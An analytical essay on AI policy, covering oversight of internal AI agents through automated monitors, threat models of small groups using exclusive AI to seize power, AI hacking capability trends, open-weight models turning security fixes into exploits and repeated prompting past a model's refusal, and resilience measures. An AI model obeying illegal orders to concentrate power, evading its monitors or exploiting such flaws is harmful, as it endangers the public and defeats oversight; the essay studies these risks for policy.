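Oversight would also have to cover the whole company. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week Astra's share of certain training work fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, and their computing use there offset about 85% of the decline. An examiner who watched only the newest model would have missed the work that moved.

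The volume of work makes human inspection difficult. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a person, according to Raj. An outside examiner would mostly have to judge whether the monitors work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company has said it will give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. This resembles Toner's resident examiners, except that Anthropic is offering the access voluntarily.

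### Power from exclusive access

A system that works perfectly could also be dangerous if only a few people controlled it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues warn that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might gain enough power to take over a state. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid AI self-improvement to turn small differences in technical skill among companies and governments into large differences in capability and power.

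Suppose the best public system is three months behind the best one inside a laboratory. If research became ten times as fast, those three months would contain as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. Competitors would have to speed up too, just to stop the laboratory's lead from growing.

The concern depends on several further assumptions. The group would have to keep its system secret or restricted, and so give up revenue that it might need for more chips. The system would have to obey the group even when its orders were plainly illegal. Other employees, competitors and the government would have to miss what was happening or fail to stop it. The group would also need a way to turn its technical advantage into control over soldiers, officials and money.

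Because of that last requirement, slow adoption could still help. People who seize power have usually needed many others to carry out their orders, and some of them can refuse. An army or civil service keeps that check as long as it relies on people, but may lose it if it hands the work to AI agents. However, an AI system good enough at persuasion or cyberattacks might get around the check even if the army or civil service had adopted no AI.

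## Does slow adoption give institutions time to prepare?

Slow adoption by institutions delays the harm they cause by using AI, such as wrongly refusing benefits claims, but it doesn't delay attackers who use AI. The claim that society has time to adapt therefore doesn't settle who has that time or what they could do with it.

### Time to notice and correct

Suppose a country has 100 benefits offices that each decide 1,000 claims a month. The offices start adopting an AI system that wrongly refuses 20 more claims per office each month than the staff did. Once someone exposes the fault, every office switches the system off.

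| Speed of adoption | Months until someone exposes the fault | Offices using the system by then | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new office a month | 18 | 18 | 3,420 |
| Ten new offices a month | 18 | 100 | 27,000 |
| One new office a month | 36 | 36 | 13,320 |
| Ten new offices a month | 6 | 60 | 4,200 |

If a court case exposes the fault after 18 months, slow adoption spares about 87% of the people whom fast adoption would have harmed. But the advantage shrinks if officials relax because adoption is slow. If they let the fault run for 36 months, wrong refusals nearly quadruple. Fast adoption with an effective audit at six months does almost as well as slow adoption that relies on the courts.

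Slow adoption also produces evidence of faults more slowly. If officials noticed the fault only after about 1,000 wrong refusals, they would notice it in the third month under fast adoption and in the tenth under slow adoption, but roughly the same number of people would be harmed. The extra months help much more when discovery takes a fixed time, as an appeal does, than when it depends on the number of wrong refusals.

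Someone also has to connect the harm to its cause. In their April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute which harms social media causes. A wrongly refused claim is easier to trace, like a vehicle failure, if the office records which decisions the AI system made. If the staff gradually lost the skill to judge claims themselves, that would be much harder to trace.

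Slow adoption can help workers in a similar way. If employers take ten years to hand a type of work over to AI, a government can see from the early cases who is losing pay, and change training and benefits before most employers follow. But even when adoption is slow on average, some workers can be affected without such warning. Translators and copywriters lost work early, and slow adoption in courts and hospitals didn't help them.

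Waiting has drawbacks too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people already ask chatbots how to deal with complicated tax and welfare rules, while governments are far behind in offering such help. But they also criticise New York City for moving too fast with a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

### Defenders who adopt slowly

A hospital that wants AI to search its network for weaknesses has to find the money, choose a supplier, check that the tool won't interrupt equipment on the wards, and assign someone to act on the results. Caution about new tools protects patients from badly tested diagnostic tools, but it can also delay the hospital's defences against cyberattacks.

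An old prediction model isn't in itself a security weakness, because a hospital can run it on a fully updated server. More than 100 organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model for about three years after its replacement came out, but this doesn't show that they neglected security updates. The two kinds of delay could have a common cause, such as a shortage of technical staff. To test that, a researcher would need data on model age and security updates from the same organisations.

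The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a well-known example of slow patching. A self-spreading program locked computers and demanded a ransom, disrupting hospitals across England. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier in the versions it still supported. The attack shows that a fix can be available in time and still fail to protect the people who need it. But one attack doesn't establish how long hospitals usually take to install updates, and it is even weaker evidence about water companies or local councils.

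AI can make that delay more dangerous. According to an October 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix and work out the flaw it corrects. Even users who installed every update on the day it arrived were therefore exposed for a while. An organisation that takes two months to approve each update is exposed for two months longer.

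In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. This is an opinion, but it fits what WannaCry showed.

Suppliers can do some of the defenders' work. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. If a supplier finds and fixes a flaw this way, thousands of organisations benefit without adopting any AI, though they still have to install the fix. A supplier also can't correct a weak password or a badly configured network inside a hospital.

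### Comparing the clocks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, estimates how long a hacking task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every eight months according to a November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to a February 2026 estimate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

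The time institutions have to prepare also depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones, which only their developers can run. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capabilities. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the hacking lag at six to seven months. These estimates come from different tests and models, so they don't show whether the lag is still shrinking.

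| Clock | Time or date | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tasks AI can complete | Doubling in 8 months, later 4.7 | A rate of growth, with no end point |
| Open-weight models, general capabilities | 4 months behind on average | Anyone can download what was recently the frontier |
| Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months behind, or 6 to 7 | The same for hacking skills |
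| EU duties for high-risk AI | December 2027 and August 2028 | Legal duties begin |
| Replacing Epic's first sepsis model | Over 100 organisations still using it after about three years | An unfinished changeover |

It is tempting to read down this table and conclude that the law is losing a race. At the start of December 2026, the earlier EU deadline was 12 months away. If hacking tasks kept doubling in length every 4.7 months, AI would be completing tasks about six times as long by then. But a doubling time is a rate and a deadline is a date. To turn the rate into a date, someone has to choose a starting level and a level that matters:

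months needed = doubling time × log₂(level that matters / present level)

In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would take 23 months at the faster rate and 39 at the slower one. If the level that mattered were 32 minutes, reaching it would require one doubling, which would take 4.7 or eight months. Nobody knows which task length corresponds to a serious increase in real attacks, and a task twice as long needn't be twice as dangerous.

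Past results also show that such a calculation can be a poor forecast. By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 was released, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking when it came out, so the comparison overstates the jump, and six tasks is a very small sample. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction or a fixed law. Its tests also don't show how well these models would do against real systems with active defenders.

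The EU deadlines are for high-risk duties, which apply to organisations that supply or use AI for purposes such as lending and hiring. These duties may protect a loan applicant from a bad model, but they don't address hacking by criminals, who won't register their AI agents with a regulator. Protection may also start before or after the deadline, since companies can comply early and authorities can enforce late.

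The lag of open-weight models is easier to compare with the time defenders need. Suppose a closed frontier model finds a flaw in a hospital's software on 1 January, and the supplier issues a fix on 1 February. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model able to find the same flaw appears between May and August. A hospital that installs the fix within two months finishes by April, before the open model appears, but one that takes a year gives attackers with that model six to nine months to exploit the flaw.

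AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems". A small hospital may have no such access and depend entirely on its supplier. Attackers may not need the open model. The criminals who used ARTEX had connected it to closed models as well as open ones. If attackers can work out the flaw from the published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, the slow hospital is exposed for a full year, starting in February.

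An open-weight model that is only a few months behind the best closed models can still be much less capable when those models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview.

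### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time to make society better at withstanding harm. In April 2025 they grouped the measures they favour into four kinds.

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules for high-stakes developers |
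| Prepare specific defences | Early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to use AI |
| Spread AI and control over it more widely | Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one |

They think most of this would help however AI develops. The exception is spreading AI more widely, which they admit might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend spreading AI cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

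Much of the programme puts the defence close to the target rather than inside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster. An email filter, a browser that blocks malicious sites and a member of staff who knows the warning signs can each stop the fraud, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Similarly, in biology, suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments can track dangerous materials.

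In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses need simulated attacks that use AI to find their weak points, as technology companies already have. They also want rewards for finding and reporting flaws to cover much more than technology companies' products. They call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient.

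Kapoor and Narayanan's first objection to restricting access is that it would be hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to train capable models and have published their code, data and methods. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so a government would have to monitor more and more computers to prevent it. Malicious developers could ignore a licensing rule. They argue that governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and even paid access to closed ones, to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

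They also think restriction makes society more fragile, because more organisations would depend on the same few models. They cite as a precedent the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A stolen model or a cheaper training method could suddenly defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. Researchers outside the few licensed companies would also lose the deep access they need to study safety.

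Kapoor and Narayanan offer encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted its export, sought guaranteed access to private messages and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is only partly convincing, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while the same skilled hacking agent can protect one network and break into another. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention a less favourable precedent, in which people accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

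The programme's greatest weakness is that governments haven't carried it out. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the long-standing complaint that governments are "massively underinvesting" in areas such as pandemic prevention. In 2026 they called the government's record on resilience underwhelming. They blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision, while resilience needs legislators, agencies and local organisations to work together.

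This admission is awkward for the normal technology view, because its economic forecast depends on institutions changing slowly, while its defence against misuse depends on many of the same institutions changing fast enough. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the answer is to improve ordinary policymaking, which would also help with the next dangerous technology. That may be right over 20 years, but the improvements would come too late for a hospital that has to install a fix by May.

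### Buying time

People who favour restrictions can point to the gap between what defenders should do and what they have done. If hospitals and councils need a year to prepare and have four months, delaying the attackers has some value. In the earlier example, withholding the open-weight model for three more months would cut the slow hospital's exposure from between six and nine months to between three and six. It would make no difference to the hospital that finished in April. A delay therefore helps most where defenders are slow but still preparing, and doesn't help where they have stopped making progress.

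AISI's findings strengthen the case for caution about open release, although AISI also stresses the benefits of open models for privacy, research and cost. A developer can monitor a closed model, block a user or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove most of its safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. Open models can also make attacks cheaper. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

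In *Locked Down*, a commentary on the politics of AI security, Leicht expects that open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today, unless governments intervene. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That finding supports security officials' case for controls, but it equally supports Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about enforcement, because a regulator that can inspect a few large data centres can't inspect millions of home computers.

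The choice is harder because defenders need good tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the open systems that helped his company during OpenAI's breach could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos thinks he overstates this. Both could be partly right, because a company with expert staff can start using an open model the same day, but a small hospital probably can't.

A government could give defenders early access and delay everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan are more open to this than their general position suggests. They accept that testing models before release, if companies do it well, could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework now provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but doesn't cover open-source models.

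Restricting release gives selected defenders more time with a capability that most attackers lack, whereas slowing development delays new capabilities for both sides. Slowing development still gives defenders more months for work that needs no new AI, such as installing updates, replacing unsupported machines and testing backups. If the doubling time went from 4.7 months back to eight, a fourfold increase in the length of hacking tasks AI can complete would take 16 months instead of just over nine. But this helps only if all the leading developers slow down and hospitals use the extra months to prepare.

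### What both camps accept

The two camps disagree much less about what governments should do now. In July 2025, Kapoor, one of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop that looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised when it failed to find any. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which followed in November, includes several policies that both camps support:

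- Developers and users should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. They shouldn't rely on alignment as the only defence.
- Nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should regularly evaluate systems during training as well as at the end.
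- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and give independent safety researchers legal protection.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI development and to coordinate defences that companies can't put in place themselves.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvement in secret, and information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents should reach the public quickly.

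Both camps also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it, though they don't recommend forcing it into everything as fast as possible. They therefore disagree with anyone who welcomes slow adoption as a safety measure in itself.

The agreement doesn't cover the hardest choices, such as whether governments should restrict open-weight models or slow frontier development. The two camps also expect different results from the measures they share. The *AI 2027* team thinks that controls on misaligned systems will eventually fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to keep working. An audit during training would be useful to either camp, because it could reveal a dangerous system before anyone outside the laboratory had adopted it.

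In May 2026, six months after the joint statement, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks AI could complete would have more than doubled while governments left these uncontroversial measures undone. Slow adoption can't make up for this inaction, because an extra year helps a hospital only if its staff use it to fix the weaknesses an attacker would have exploited, before the attack comes.
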